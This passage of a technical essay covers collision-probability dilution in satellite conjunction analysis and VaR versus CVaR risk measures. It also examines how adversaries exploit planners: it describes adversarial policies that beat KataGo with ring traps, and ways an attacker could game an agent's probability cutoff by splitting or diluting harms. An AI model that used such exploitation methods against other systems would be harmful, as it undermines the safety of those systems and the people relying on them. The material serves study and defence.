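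Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, explain when a lower collision probability would make sense. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide, and one fires a poorly controlled thruster in a random direction. The stronger and more variable the push, the more likely the satellites are to miss each other, because the path of the one that fired really does vary. Poor tracking data change only the estimate of that path, so they don't make the satellites any safer.

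Balch and colleagues put the uncertainties at hundreds of meters in most analyses, and at kilometers more than a week before the conjunction. A typical conjunction therefore starts with a diluted probability, which rises as new tracking data arrive and then usually drops sharply once the data show that the objects will miss each other. The conjunction with a probability of 12 in a million would still be well above the level at which NASA's analysts start paying attention. The danger is that the data may not improve enough before the operator has to decide.

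### How many collisions would a fixed threshold miss?

Suppose two objects are heading for a direct hit. Because of the tracking errors, the estimated miss distance is usually not zero. With an uncertainty of 2,000 m, it exceeds 2.4 km half of the time. Under the simplified formula, the chance that the computed probability stays below a threshold $t$ is

$$\Pr[\text{missed}] = \frac{2ts^2}{R^2},$$

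or 100% if the right-hand side is greater than one. The table shows the result for two thresholds. Balch and colleagues used the higher one, 4.4 in 10,000, because NASA's analysts at the time treated conjunctions above it as high risk.

| Uncertainty divided by combined radius | Direct hits missed, threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 | Direct hits missed, threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 2% |
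| 20 | 35% | 8% |
| 50 | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

The lower threshold that NASA now recommends detects many more collisions, but detection still becomes impossible once the uncertainty exceeds about 71 times the combined radius, up from about 34 times with the higher threshold. Real uncertainties are also rarely equal in both directions, so the share of missed collisions varies between conjunctions.

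NASA also advises operators to maneuver if the estimated miss distance is smaller than the two objects' combined radius, whatever the calculated collision probability. This rule adds almost no protection when the tracking data are poor. With a combined radius of 10 m and an uncertainty of 2,000 m, only about one in 80,000 direct hits would have an estimated miss distance below 10 m.

### The false confidence theorem

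Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of collision and of no collision must add up to 100%. Poor data provide little evidence for either outcome, but a low probability of collision still means a high probability of safety. If the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined radius, an analyst will always calculate at least a 99.5% probability of safety, even if the satellites are about to collide.

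They call this *false confidence* and prove that it isn't limited to satellites. Suppose someone estimates a fixed quantity $\theta$ from data with random errors, and describes the result with a probability density, as Bayesian statisticians usually do. The theorem says that for any true value of $\theta$, and any $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that doesn't contain $\theta$ but satisfies

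$$\Pr\big[\,P(A \mid \text{data}) \ge 1-\alpha\,\big] \ge p.$$

When $\alpha$ is small and $p$ is close to 1, this means at least one false statement will almost always receive a very high probability.

1. With probability at least $p$, the density nowhere exceeds some finite height $\eta$.
2. Draw a region $B$ around the true value, with a volume of $\alpha/\eta$.
3. The probability of $B$ is then at most its volume times $\eta$, which is $\alpha$.
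4. Everything outside $B$ therefore has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. But the true value is inside $B$, so the statement that it lies outside is false.

For example, suppose a pole is exactly 2 m long and someone measures it with a Gaussian error of 1 mm. The statement "the length differs from 2 m by more than 0.01 mm" is false, but it gets a probability of at least 99.2% whatever the measured length is.

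Few people would care about that statement, and the theorem doesn't prove that probabilities are misleading about the questions people do care about. Balch and colleagues acknowledge that one has to check this in each application. They think probabilities are misleading about satellite collisions, because "the satellites will not collide", like the statement about the pole, covers everything outside a small region. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) also treats probability dilution as a special case of false confidence.

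Their remedy is to draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and treat a collision as possible whenever the two ellipsoids overlap, with an allowance for the satellites' size. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations contains the true position about 99.89% of the time. Both ellipsoids contain the true positions at least 99.77% of the time, so the rule misses at most 0.23% of collisions. These figures assume that the errors are Gaussian and that their estimated spread is correct.

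Poor tracking data make the uncertainty ellipsoids larger, so the rule becomes more cautious. If the ellipsoids overlap and there is time, the operator can collect more tracking data to shrink them before deciding whether to maneuver.

### What would more caution cost?

In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman defend NASA's use of collision probability. They agree that a low probability calculated from poor data doesn't show that a satellite is safe. They compare this situation to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large parking lot. The cars are probably not next to each other, but there is no evidence that they are far apart. However, they deny that this lack of evidence is a reason to maneuver.

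They tested two more cautious methods on about 11,000 conjunctions of 12 NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018. The *maximum probability* method calculates how high the collision probability could become if better tracking reduced the uncertainty but left the estimated miss distance unchanged. In one archived conjunction, the ordinary probability was 0.69 in a million and the maximum was 460 in a million. The other method, a simplified version of the ellipsoid rule, requires a maneuver if the circle of relative positions that would mean a collision touches the 95% confidence region for the true relative position. The table shows how many conjunctions with diluted probabilities would have required a maneuver.

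| Time of decision before closest approach | Ordinary probability | Maximum probability | 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

A day before the closest approach, the maximum probability method more than doubled the number of maneuvers for conjunctions with diluted probabilities, and the 95% region increased it tenfold. Using a 90% or 99% region instead made little difference. Conjunctions with diluted probabilities made up only 40% to 45% of those that required action, so the maximum probability method would have raised the total number of maneuvers by a factor of about 1.6.

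Hejduk and colleagues thought operators might manage this increase at the time, but not after the US Air Force switched on a new radar, the Space Fence. Some people expected it to enlarge the catalog by a factor of three to ten, mostly with small objects that only one sensor would track. Hejduk and colleagues wrote before the radar entered service, so this part of their argument depends on a forecast, though the tenfold increase with the 95% region does not.

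Each maneuver also carries risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupts the satellite's scientific work. Poor tracking data make maneuvers more disruptive because the satellite has to move further. In the earlier example, meeting NASA's collision probability goal of 3.2 in a million requires an estimated miss distance of about 515 m if the uncertainty is 141 m, but 3.3 km if it is 2,000 m.

For these reasons, Hejduk and colleagues assume by default that the satellites will miss each other and require evidence before a maneuver. They add that operators already accept a much larger risk from debris that nobody can track. About 500,000 pieces in orbit were at least 1 cm across, large enough to destroy most satellites, but the catalog contained only about 22,000 objects. They propose treating an ambiguous conjunction as a small addition to this risk.

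The comparison with untracked debris is not very convincing, because operators can't reduce that risk but can reduce the risk from objects they track. The stronger argument for a fixed threshold is that it directs maneuvers to the conjunctions where they prevent the most collisions. Suppose other objects are equally likely to pass at any point near the satellite, as the standard calculation assumes. With an uncertainty of 141 m and an estimated miss distance of 200 m, operators would prevent one collision for about every 1,100 maneuvers. With an uncertainty of 2,000 m, they would need about 80,000 maneuvers to prevent one. However, a fixed threshold may miss every collision for which the data are poor.

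This calculation takes the available data as given, but better tracking could resolve many ambiguous conjunctions. A fixed threshold gives an operator little reason to pay for better tracking. An operator that only wanted to avoid maneuvers could even prefer poor data, like the planner that saved money by leaving its sensor off.

In its handbook, NASA still recommends collision probability as the main measure. It describes the method of Balch and colleagues as one of several more conservative options that operators may choose, but says its own method and threshold have historically provided a sustainable balance between safety and the effect on missions. It also tells operators to check whether the data are good enough to act on, since a maneuver based on bad data could make a collision more likely.

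### Two proposals from 2025

*Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) replaces the collision probability with a measure of how compatible the data are with a collision. If $D$ is the miss distance that random tracking data would produce, and $d$ is the one the operator actually calculated, the confidence in a collision is

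$$C = \Pr[D \ge d \mid \text{true distance} = R].$$

$C$ is the chance that two objects that only just touch would appear to miss each other by at least $d$. If $C$ is very small, the data are good evidence against a collision. An operator that maneuvers whenever $C$ is at least 1% will fail to act on at most 1% of impending collisions, however poor the data are.

The paper also disputes the diagnosis by Balch and colleagues. Its method prevents dilution by guarding against false confidence in only the statement that matters here, that the satellites will miss each other. It also objects that the *belief* in a collision, a measure from the theory that Balch and colleagues use, is zero half of the time when two satellites are about to graze each other. But this objection doesn't affect their ellipsoid rule, under which operators respond whenever a collision is still plausible.

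Elkantassi and colleagues instead use a statistical test of the true miss distance. If the uncertainty is equal in both directions, the test gives a p-value of

$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{d-R}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. This is the probability of being past a straight wall that touches the collision circle. The test therefore avoids dilution by treating the other satellite as if it were a wall. Elkantassi and colleagues prove that the p-value is never lower than the collision probability, including when the uncertainties are unequal.

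The table applies the measures to the earlier example, with a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss distance of 200 m.

| Measure | Uncertainty of 50 m | 141 m | 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.0007% | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| Maximum probability | 0.0007% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Confidence in a collision | 0.04% | 37% | 99.5% |
| P-value for the miss distance | 0.007% | 9% | 46% |

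The 99.5% in the last column means that the data provide practically no evidence against a collision, not that a collision is almost certain. The numbers in the last two rows need different thresholds from those used for a collision probability.

Under the simplified formula, the confidence rule is nearly equivalent to a collision probability threshold that falls as the uncertainty grows. To miss at most 1% of direct hits with a combined radius of 10 m, an operator would need a threshold of about 1 in 40,000 at an uncertainty of 141 m, and about 1 in 8 million at 2,000 m. The choice between the methods is therefore largely between keeping the probability threshold constant and keeping the share of missed collisions constant.

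Keeping the share of missed collisions constant means flagging many more conjunctions. Elkantassi and colleagues compared their test with the usual method on about 75,000 real conjunctions, using data from about 12 hours before the closest approach. The team included Hejduk, who had defended NASA's practice. The collision probability was at least 1 in 10,000 in 315 cases. The p-value was above the same level in 11,576 cases, about 37 times as many, including all of the 315. Raising the p-value threshold to 10% reduced the number to 5,246 but excluded 79 of the 315.

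Nobody knows which of these warnings were justified, because the dataset contains no recorded collisions. More precise tracking data would help, though. When Elkantassi and colleagues reduced all the standard deviations to a tenth of their original values, the number of conjunctions with a p-value above 1 in 10,000 fell from 11,576 to 1,791.

Neither proposal appears to be in operational use. The paper on confidence distributions is theoretical and includes no data from real conjunctions. Elkantassi and colleagues say their method still needs work on limiting false alarms, choosing thresholds and combining repeated observations of the same encounter.

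## Can an opponent exploit what a planner ignores?

How often an event happens in ordinary experience is a poor guide to how often it will happen once an opponent can cause it deliberately. Suppose a game program loses 1 in 1,000 games because of a weakness that its opponents aren't looking for. If 1% of opponents learn of the weakness and can exploit it 97% of the time, the program will lose about 1.07% of its games this way, more than ten times as many.

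*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared the effects of removing random moves and moves selected by an adversary from programs that had learned simplified poker by playing against themselves. The adversary's removals had 2.2 times the effect of random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times the effect in a game with 5,531 states. The programs didn't recover with further training.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

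The best-known case is an attack on KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary began with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

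Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the repaired program, it produced a different attack.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary builds a small group that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring with a move that a beginner might find, but it doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo with different amounts of search. A *visit* is one simulation in the search for a move.

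| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already far better than the best humans, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Even amateurs beat the adversary at Go. One of Wang's coauthors, an expert player, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

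According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), such rings rarely occur in human games, but a player can reliably create them with a simple strategy.

### Did KataGo overlook moves or misjudge positions?

Most of the evidence suggests that KataGo lost because it evaluated positions wrongly. Neglecting an improbable move could also have made it lose, because its search, like AlphaGo's, favors moves to which its network gives a high prior. But in games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues also changed the color of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. This test involved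 no search, so neglected moves can't explain the difference.

David Wu, who developed KataGo, suspects that the network fails to track where it started when it counts the empty points around a ring. It would then count the same points repeatedly and rate the ring as safe.

More search can correct some of these misjudgments. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake with about 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. However, an adversary trained against more search set longer traps, and the average number of moves between the decisive mistake and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games KataGo played with one million visits, it still chose a losing move when given one billion visits.

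A billion visits should be enough to try almost every legal move in the current position at least once. More likely, the network kept misevaluating the resulting positions, and the search didn't go far enough down the right lines to correct it. Those errors probably do come from neglecting improbable positions, but during training rather than search. KataGo learned from games against itself, which rarely contained large rings, so training did little to improve its evaluation of them.

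Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, found a clearer case of a neglected move. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that made no difference to who was winning. They used KataGo with 800 simulations to check that the stones were meaningless and that the tested program's new answer was wrong. In one position, two extra stones led KataGo to save four of its own stones instead of capturing a large group. The capture's prior was so small that 50 simulations weren't enough to show that the capture was good.

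When KataGo ran 50 simulations, Lan and colleagues could make it choose a losing move in 13 of 19 games and misjudge who was winning in 11. When it ran 25, they could make it choose a losing move in all 19. They found that the network relied too heavily on the most recent move. Averaging its priors over two orders of the same moves lowered the attack's success rate against the network without search from 84% to 58% when the attack added one stone, but only from 100% to 89% when it added two.

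These failures show that the weakness exists, but not that an opponent could exploit it. Lan and colleagues had no way to steer a game into such a position. Wang and colleagues, whose own adversary plays only legal moves, add that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with rings as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped beating the new versions when they used search. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

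Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

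| Defense | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so these figures don't rank the defenses. All four attackers used rings. A different attack, which didn't use a ring, also beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by tricking it into giving away two stones.

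The defenses still had some effect. *Beyond the Board*, by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds, KataGo with enough search lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train this version of KataGo, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

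Tseng and colleagues conclude that resisting a known attack takes little computation but resisting new ones takes a lot. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Faster searches might help, such as the one in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which doesn't need to train an opponent to find situations in which a program fails. Scientific American reports Wu's assessment that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

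### A threshold against impossible promises

An opponent can also exploit a planner that doesn't ignore enough. Razdan (2026), in *Bounding the Long Tail*, is concerned with AI agents that maximize expected utility and meet someone like the stranger in Pascal's Mugging. If an action has a utility of $-c$ and the agent gives a probability of $p$ to a promised reward $R$, the action's expected utility is

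$$p\,U(R) - c.$$

If $c$ is 100 and $p$ is one in a trillion, a promised utility of more than 100 trillion makes this positive. The stranger can promise any amount because they never have to deliver it, and Razdan warns that such a promise could lead an agent to hand over money, reveal secrets or hurt someone.

Razdan proposes a form of Nicolausian discounting, in which agents ignore outcomes below a probability threshold $\varepsilon$. The threshold should be at least the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception is fundamentally defective, for example because of a hardware fault, corrupted software or deception. Engineers could estimate that probability from failure rates, and Razdan suggests it might be one in ten billion or less for a well-designed system.

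The argument for this threshold is that if a hypothesis is less likely than a defect in the agent, a defect is always the better explanation of evidence for the hypothesis. Razdan therefore considers such a hypothesis useless for making decisions.

This argument holds only if a defect would produce the same evidence about as reliably. Suppose an agent watches 40 coin tosses. Any exact sequence has a probability of about one in a trillion, well below the threshold. The agent should still believe the sequence it sees, because a defect that produced a false sequence would be very unlikely to produce that particular one. The argument works better for a stranger's promise, because lying and honest strangers can say the same thing.

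Razdan also answers the objection that the rule would ignore grave risks, such as a nuclear meltdown, by arguing that most catastrophic risks are far more likely than one in ten billion and that specialized safety analyses can use other thresholds. The paper includes no experiments and leaves tests with deceptive opponents to future work.

### Ways around the threshold

The rule blocks an offer that the agent considers less likely than the threshold. But a stranger with slightly better credentials could raise the probability above the threshold. If the agent gives the promise a probability of two in ten billion, a promised utility of more than 500 billion again outweighs a loss of 100. Razdan also recommends limiting the agent's utility function, which would stop this if the limit were low enough.

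An opponent could also use the threshold to hide a harm. If an agent ignores risks below 1 in 10,000, an attacker can look for a plan whose harm the agent rates at 0.9 in 10,000. The attack rarely works if that estimate is right, but the agent bases the estimate on ordinary experience, while the attacker can make the harm almost certain. This possibility follows from the rule, and the KataGo experiments demonstrate something similar. The adversary won from positions where KataGo estimated its chance of losing as close to zero, although KataGo has no fixed threshold for ignoring a loss.

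An attacker can get a planner to ignore a harm by dividing it into less likely outcomes, even if all the planner's estimates are correct. Suppose a plan has a 0.05% chance of harm, and an attacker arranges for it to happen in one of six equally likely ways. Each has a probability of about 0.008%, so an agent that ignores outcomes below 0.01% ignores all six. Razdan's paper requires the threshold to be no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome, but this only guarantees that at least one outcome remains. A planner with a budget for total risk would count the full 0.05%. The loophole follows from arithmetic alone. In the satellite data described earlier, many small risks, each below a threshold, also add up, but nobody had divided them deliberately.

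Raising the agent's uncertainty can have a similar effect, because it can dilute the calculated collision probability until it falls below the threshold for action. Researchers have demonstrated this dilution in real satellite conjunction data, but the idea that an opponent could cause it deliberately is an inference from the formula. Near a wall, greater uncertainty makes a vehicle more cautious, so an opponent might instead use it to make the vehicle stop.

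Razdan's rule has a similar weakness. If an attacker gives an agent good reason to distrust its sensors, the agent must raise its estimated probability of a defect, and its threshold with it. If it puts that probability at 1 in 10,000, it must ignore every risk less likely than that, just when someone is interfering with it. Razdan suggests that a committee of independent agents could use a lower threshold. If three agents each fail 1 time in 10,000, at least two will fail only about 3 times in 100 million. But an opponent who can deceive one agent may be able to deceive all three in the same way.

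### Planning for an opponent

The most direct defense is to assume that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the planner, as minimax search does. The planner then uses probabilities only for events that nobody controls. Suppose burglars have tried to enter a warehouse on 1 night in 1,000, and an attempt succeeds 2% of the time. The historical risk is 0.002% per night, which a planner with a threshold of 0.01% would ignore. If the planner assumes that someone will try tonight, the risk is 2%. An agent that makes the same assumption about the stranger rejects the offer, because it treats the promise as a lie.

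Assuming the worst of everyone would be far too cautious in most settings. For example, a car that expected every other driver to aim for it could never join traffic. In Go, a complete worst-case search is impossible. Wang and colleagues suggest either using methods from poker and the board game Stratego to look for a strategy no opponent can exploit, or training against a varied population of opponents, but they didn't test either approach against their attack.

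A randomized threshold makes it harder to place a harm just below the cutoff. Suppose the planner draws its threshold uniformly at random between 0.5 and 1.5 in 10,000 for each decision. It would ignore a harm with a probability of 0.99 in 10,000 only 51% of the time, whereas a planner with a fixed threshold of 1 in 10,000 would always ignore it. But an attacker who can try five times has a 97% chance of getting the harm ignored at least once, and the planner would always ignore a harm below 0.5 in 10,000. Randomization also doesn't correct a wrong probability estimate. These results are derived from the rule, not from an experiment.

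Training against adversaries has experimental support beyond Go. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model together with an attacker model that tried to elicit harmful answers, then tested the language model with attack methods that adapt to their target. The success rates of two methods that write readable prompts fell from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. The success rate of a third method fell from 62% to 25%.

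## Is ignoring an improbable gain the same as accepting an improbable harm?

A one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 10¹² adds 1,000 to a plan's expected value, and the same chance of losing 10¹² subtracts 1,000. Expected utility theory treats the two alike, but probability cutoffs often don't. Some cutoffs remove improbable outcomes of every kind, while others apply only to harms.

Suppose plan $a$ leads to outcome $o$ with probability $p(o\mid a)$, and $u(o)$ is the outcome's utility. Nicolausian discounting with a threshold of $t$ picks the plan with the highest value of

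$$\frac{\sum_{o:\,p(o\mid a)\ge t}\, p(o\mid a)\,u(o)}{\sum_{o:\,p(o\mid a)\ge t}\, p(o\mid a)}.$$

This drops every outcome below the threshold, good or bad. A planner with a chance constraint solves a different problem:

$$\max_a \sum_o p(o\mid a)\,u(o) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[\text{harm}\mid a]\le\delta.$$

A chance constraint limits the total probability of harm, but the sum still includes every outcome. Determinization by the most likely outcome drops every other outcome, good or bad.

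The table applies these rules to two plans. The planner can reject either one without gaining or losing anything. The gamble gives up 100 for a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 10¹². The shortcut saves 100 but has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10¹². The threshold is one in a million, and the chance constraint limits the probability of the huge loss to 1%.

| Rule | Gamble | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
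| Expected utility | Accept (+900) | Reject (−900) |
| Nicolausian discounting | Reject (−100) | Accept (+100) |
| Most likely outcome | Reject (−100) | Accept (+100) |
| Chance constraint, loss also counted in the objective | Accept (+900) | Reject (−900) |
| Chance constraint, loss left out of the objective | Accept (+900) | Accept (+100) |

The last row is the usual form in engineering, where the planner minimizes fuel or time and collisions appear only in the constraint. Such a planner allows vast harms if they are improbable, but it still pursues vast gains that are also improbable.

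In most machines this combination does little damage, because the gains are small. If a planner drops outcomes with a total probability of $q$, and all utilities lie within a range of width $M$, its estimate of a plan's value changes by at most $qM$. For a delivery robot, an unexpectedly good trip might add at most 50 to utility, while a wreck subtracts 100,000. Ignoring outcomes with a total probability of one in a million then omits at most 0.00005 in expected gains but about 0.1 in expected harms. The gamble becomes a problem only for a system whose objective allows enormous rewards, such as an agent that believes a manipulator's promises.

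A limit on the probability of harm can stop some gambles of this kind. Kosonen imagines Satan offering Pascal, who maximizes expected utility, a toss of a heavily biased coin every fifty years. Heads creates an immense number of happy planets, and tails makes everyone on Earth suffer excruciating pain until the next toss. The chance of getting heads even once in all 20 million tosses is less than one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros), but Satan raises the prize until Pascal agrees. A 1% limit on the probability of mass suffering would rule this out, since the suffering is almost certain. It wouldn't stop Pascal from handing his wallet to a mugger, because it doesn't cover losing a wallet.

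### Goals that depend on an unlikely success

A planner can also miss a goal because it ignores the improbable event that leads to it. This is why the most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan never finished a journey in the 2004 travel problem. Truncation sampling similarly removes apt but unusual words along with the nonsense.

Nicolausian discounting leads to the same mistake if the planner applies it to one attempt at a time. Suppose each image from a telescope has a 1 in 20,000 chance of capturing a rare explosion, and the planner ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000. The planner treats every image as worthless and never starts. But a plan to take a million images is practically certain to capture at least one explosion, so a planner that applies the threshold to the whole plan would start.

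A chance constraint on harm leaves an improbable gain in the objective, so the planner still considers it, but a chance constraint on success can rule it out. Suppose a designer requires a rescue drone to have at least a 90% chance of finding a missing hiker, and the best search has a 30% chance. No plan meets the requirement, so the drone stays on the ground. If the designer instead had it maximize the probability of finding the hiker, with a separate limit on crashes, the drone would go out and search.

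### Two losses under one limit

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but not its severity. Suppose a planner may run at most a 1% risk of losing anything. Plan A has a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000,000, so it is allowed. Plan B has a 1.1% chance of losing 10, so it is not. Plan A's expected loss is 9,000, and Plan B's is 0.11.

In finance, a limit of this kind is called a *value-at-risk* limit. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, define the value at risk (VaR) of a random cost $Z$ at level $\alpha$ as

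$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{z : \Pr[Z>z]\le\alpha\},$$

the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with a probability of at most $\alpha$. Requiring $\text{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\le 0$ is therefore the same as requiring $\Pr[Z>0]\le\alpha$, which is a chance constraint. At the 1% level, plan A has a VaR of 0 and plan B has a VaR of 10.

CVaR (conditional value at risk) instead averages the cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For plan A, the worst 1% consists of the 0.9% of cases that lose 1,000,000 and another 0.1% that lose nothing, so the average is 900,000. For plan B, every case in the worst 1% loses 10, so the average is 10. CVaR ranks the plans as most people would. It also has a convenient formula,

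$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_z\left\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-z,\,0)\big]\right\},$$

which is convex in the cost and so much easier to optimize than VaR.

Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or 10¹⁰, with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, the second controller has the lower VaR (1.99 compared with 2) because VaR doesn't depend on how high the largest cost is. Its CVaR is about 6.7 billion, compared with 2.67 for the first.

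A designer can partly correct this with several chance constraints, like the personal aircraft's separate limits for missed stops and storms. Limiting the chance of any loss to 2% and the chance of losing more than 1,000 to 0.01% would allow plan B and rule out plan A. But the planner would still treat a loss of 1,001 the same as a loss of a billion.

### How investors respond to a probability limit

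A VaR limit can make a planner's worst losses larger, even when its objective already gives it a reason to avoid large losses. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, found this for investors who maximize the expected utility of their final wealth and must keep the probability of ending below a set floor at or under $\alpha$.

The result depends on the price of insurance. Money is most valuable when markets have crashed, so a contract that pays out then costs more, relative to its probability, than one that pays out in good times. The table shows a simplified case with three kinds of year. The investor starts with 100, has logarithmic utility and wants to end with at least 90. A contract that pays 1 costs 0.835 today if it pays in an ordinary year, 0.135 if it pays in a bad year, and 0.03 if it pays in a crisis, which is three times the probability of a crisis.

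| Restriction on the investor | Wealth after an ordinary year (90%) | After a bad year (9%) | After a crisis (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107.8 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| At most a 1% chance of ending below 90 | 104.1 | 90 | 32.2 |
| Price of insuring all shortfalls below 90 is at most 1 | 103.2 | 90 | 56.7 |
| Never below 90 | 102.0 | 90 | 90 |

With the 1% limit, the investor insures against the bad year but not against the crisis, because the crisis is the most expensive to insure and the limit allows the investor to leave it uncovered. Paying for the insurance leaves less money for the other years, so the investor ends up poorer in a crisis than with no limit.

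Basak and Shapiro prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. The investor always leaves the worst states uninsured, and the total probability of those states is exactly $\alpha$, whatever the investor's wealth or attitude to risk. Under standard assumptions about utility and prices, the expected extreme losses are at least as large as without the limit. Shortly before the deadline, the limit can also lead an investor who is close to the floor to bet more on stocks, because a gain might lift the investor over the floor and the limit doesn't restrict how far below it the investor may fall.

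In Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, however, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger with the VaR limit than without it. They propose limiting expected losses instead, as in the third row of the table. The investor then partly insures against the worst states and never holds a larger share of stocks than an unrestricted investor would. Losses under the VaR limit were often two to ten times as large as under this alternative, but the ratio depends heavily on how strict the alternative is. For an investor with logarithmic utility, a one-year horizon and a 5% VaR limit, the ratio was about 9.9 when expected losses were capped at 0.5% of initial wealth and about 2.6 when they were capped at 2%.

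Later models qualify the finding. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that the jumps push the investor towards full insurance, which reduces the problem. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds that an investor who underestimates the jumps will fail to meet the limit. The effect on markets is also uncertain. Basak and Shapiro predict that investors with VaR limits make falling markets more volatile, whereas Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that such investors tend to reduce volatility.

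The result applies to machines only where the worst harms are also the most expensive to avoid. Heating oil is a plausible case. The coldest winter requires the largest stock, and running out then does the most damage, so a scheduler with a 1% limit would save the most money by leaving that winter uncovered. The condition may not hold for a vehicle, since avoiding a pedestrian may take less fuel than avoiding a traffic cone.

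### The case for coherent risk measures

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should use measures of risk that satisfy certain axioms. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. The deposit is the robot's measured risk. A measure is *coherent* if it satisfies four conditions:

- If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large (monotonicity).
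- Adding a certain cost to every outcome raises the deposit by the same amount (translation invariance).
- Doubling every cost doubles the deposit (positive homogeneity).
- The deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits (subadditivity).

VaR fails the last condition. Suppose each of two robots independently has a 0.9% chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000. At the 1% level, each has a VaR of zero, so neither owner pays a deposit. But the chance that at least one causes a loss is about 1.8%, so the pair has a VaR of 1,000,000. A company could avoid the deposit by certifying its robots one at a time. With CVaR, the deposit would be 900,000 for each robot alone and about 1,008,000 for the pair.

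Another common measure, the average cost plus the variance, violates monotonicity. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same circumstances. The first never has a higher cost than the second, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, so a robot that minimizes this measure picks the second.

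Majumdar and Pavone add two axioms. Combining costs that always rise and fall together must bring no benefit, and plans with the same distribution of costs must be equally risky. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. The axioms rule out VaR, but they don't settle how cautious a robot should be, because average cost and worst-case cost both satisfy them. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) also recommends coherent measures and lists entropic value at risk as another example.

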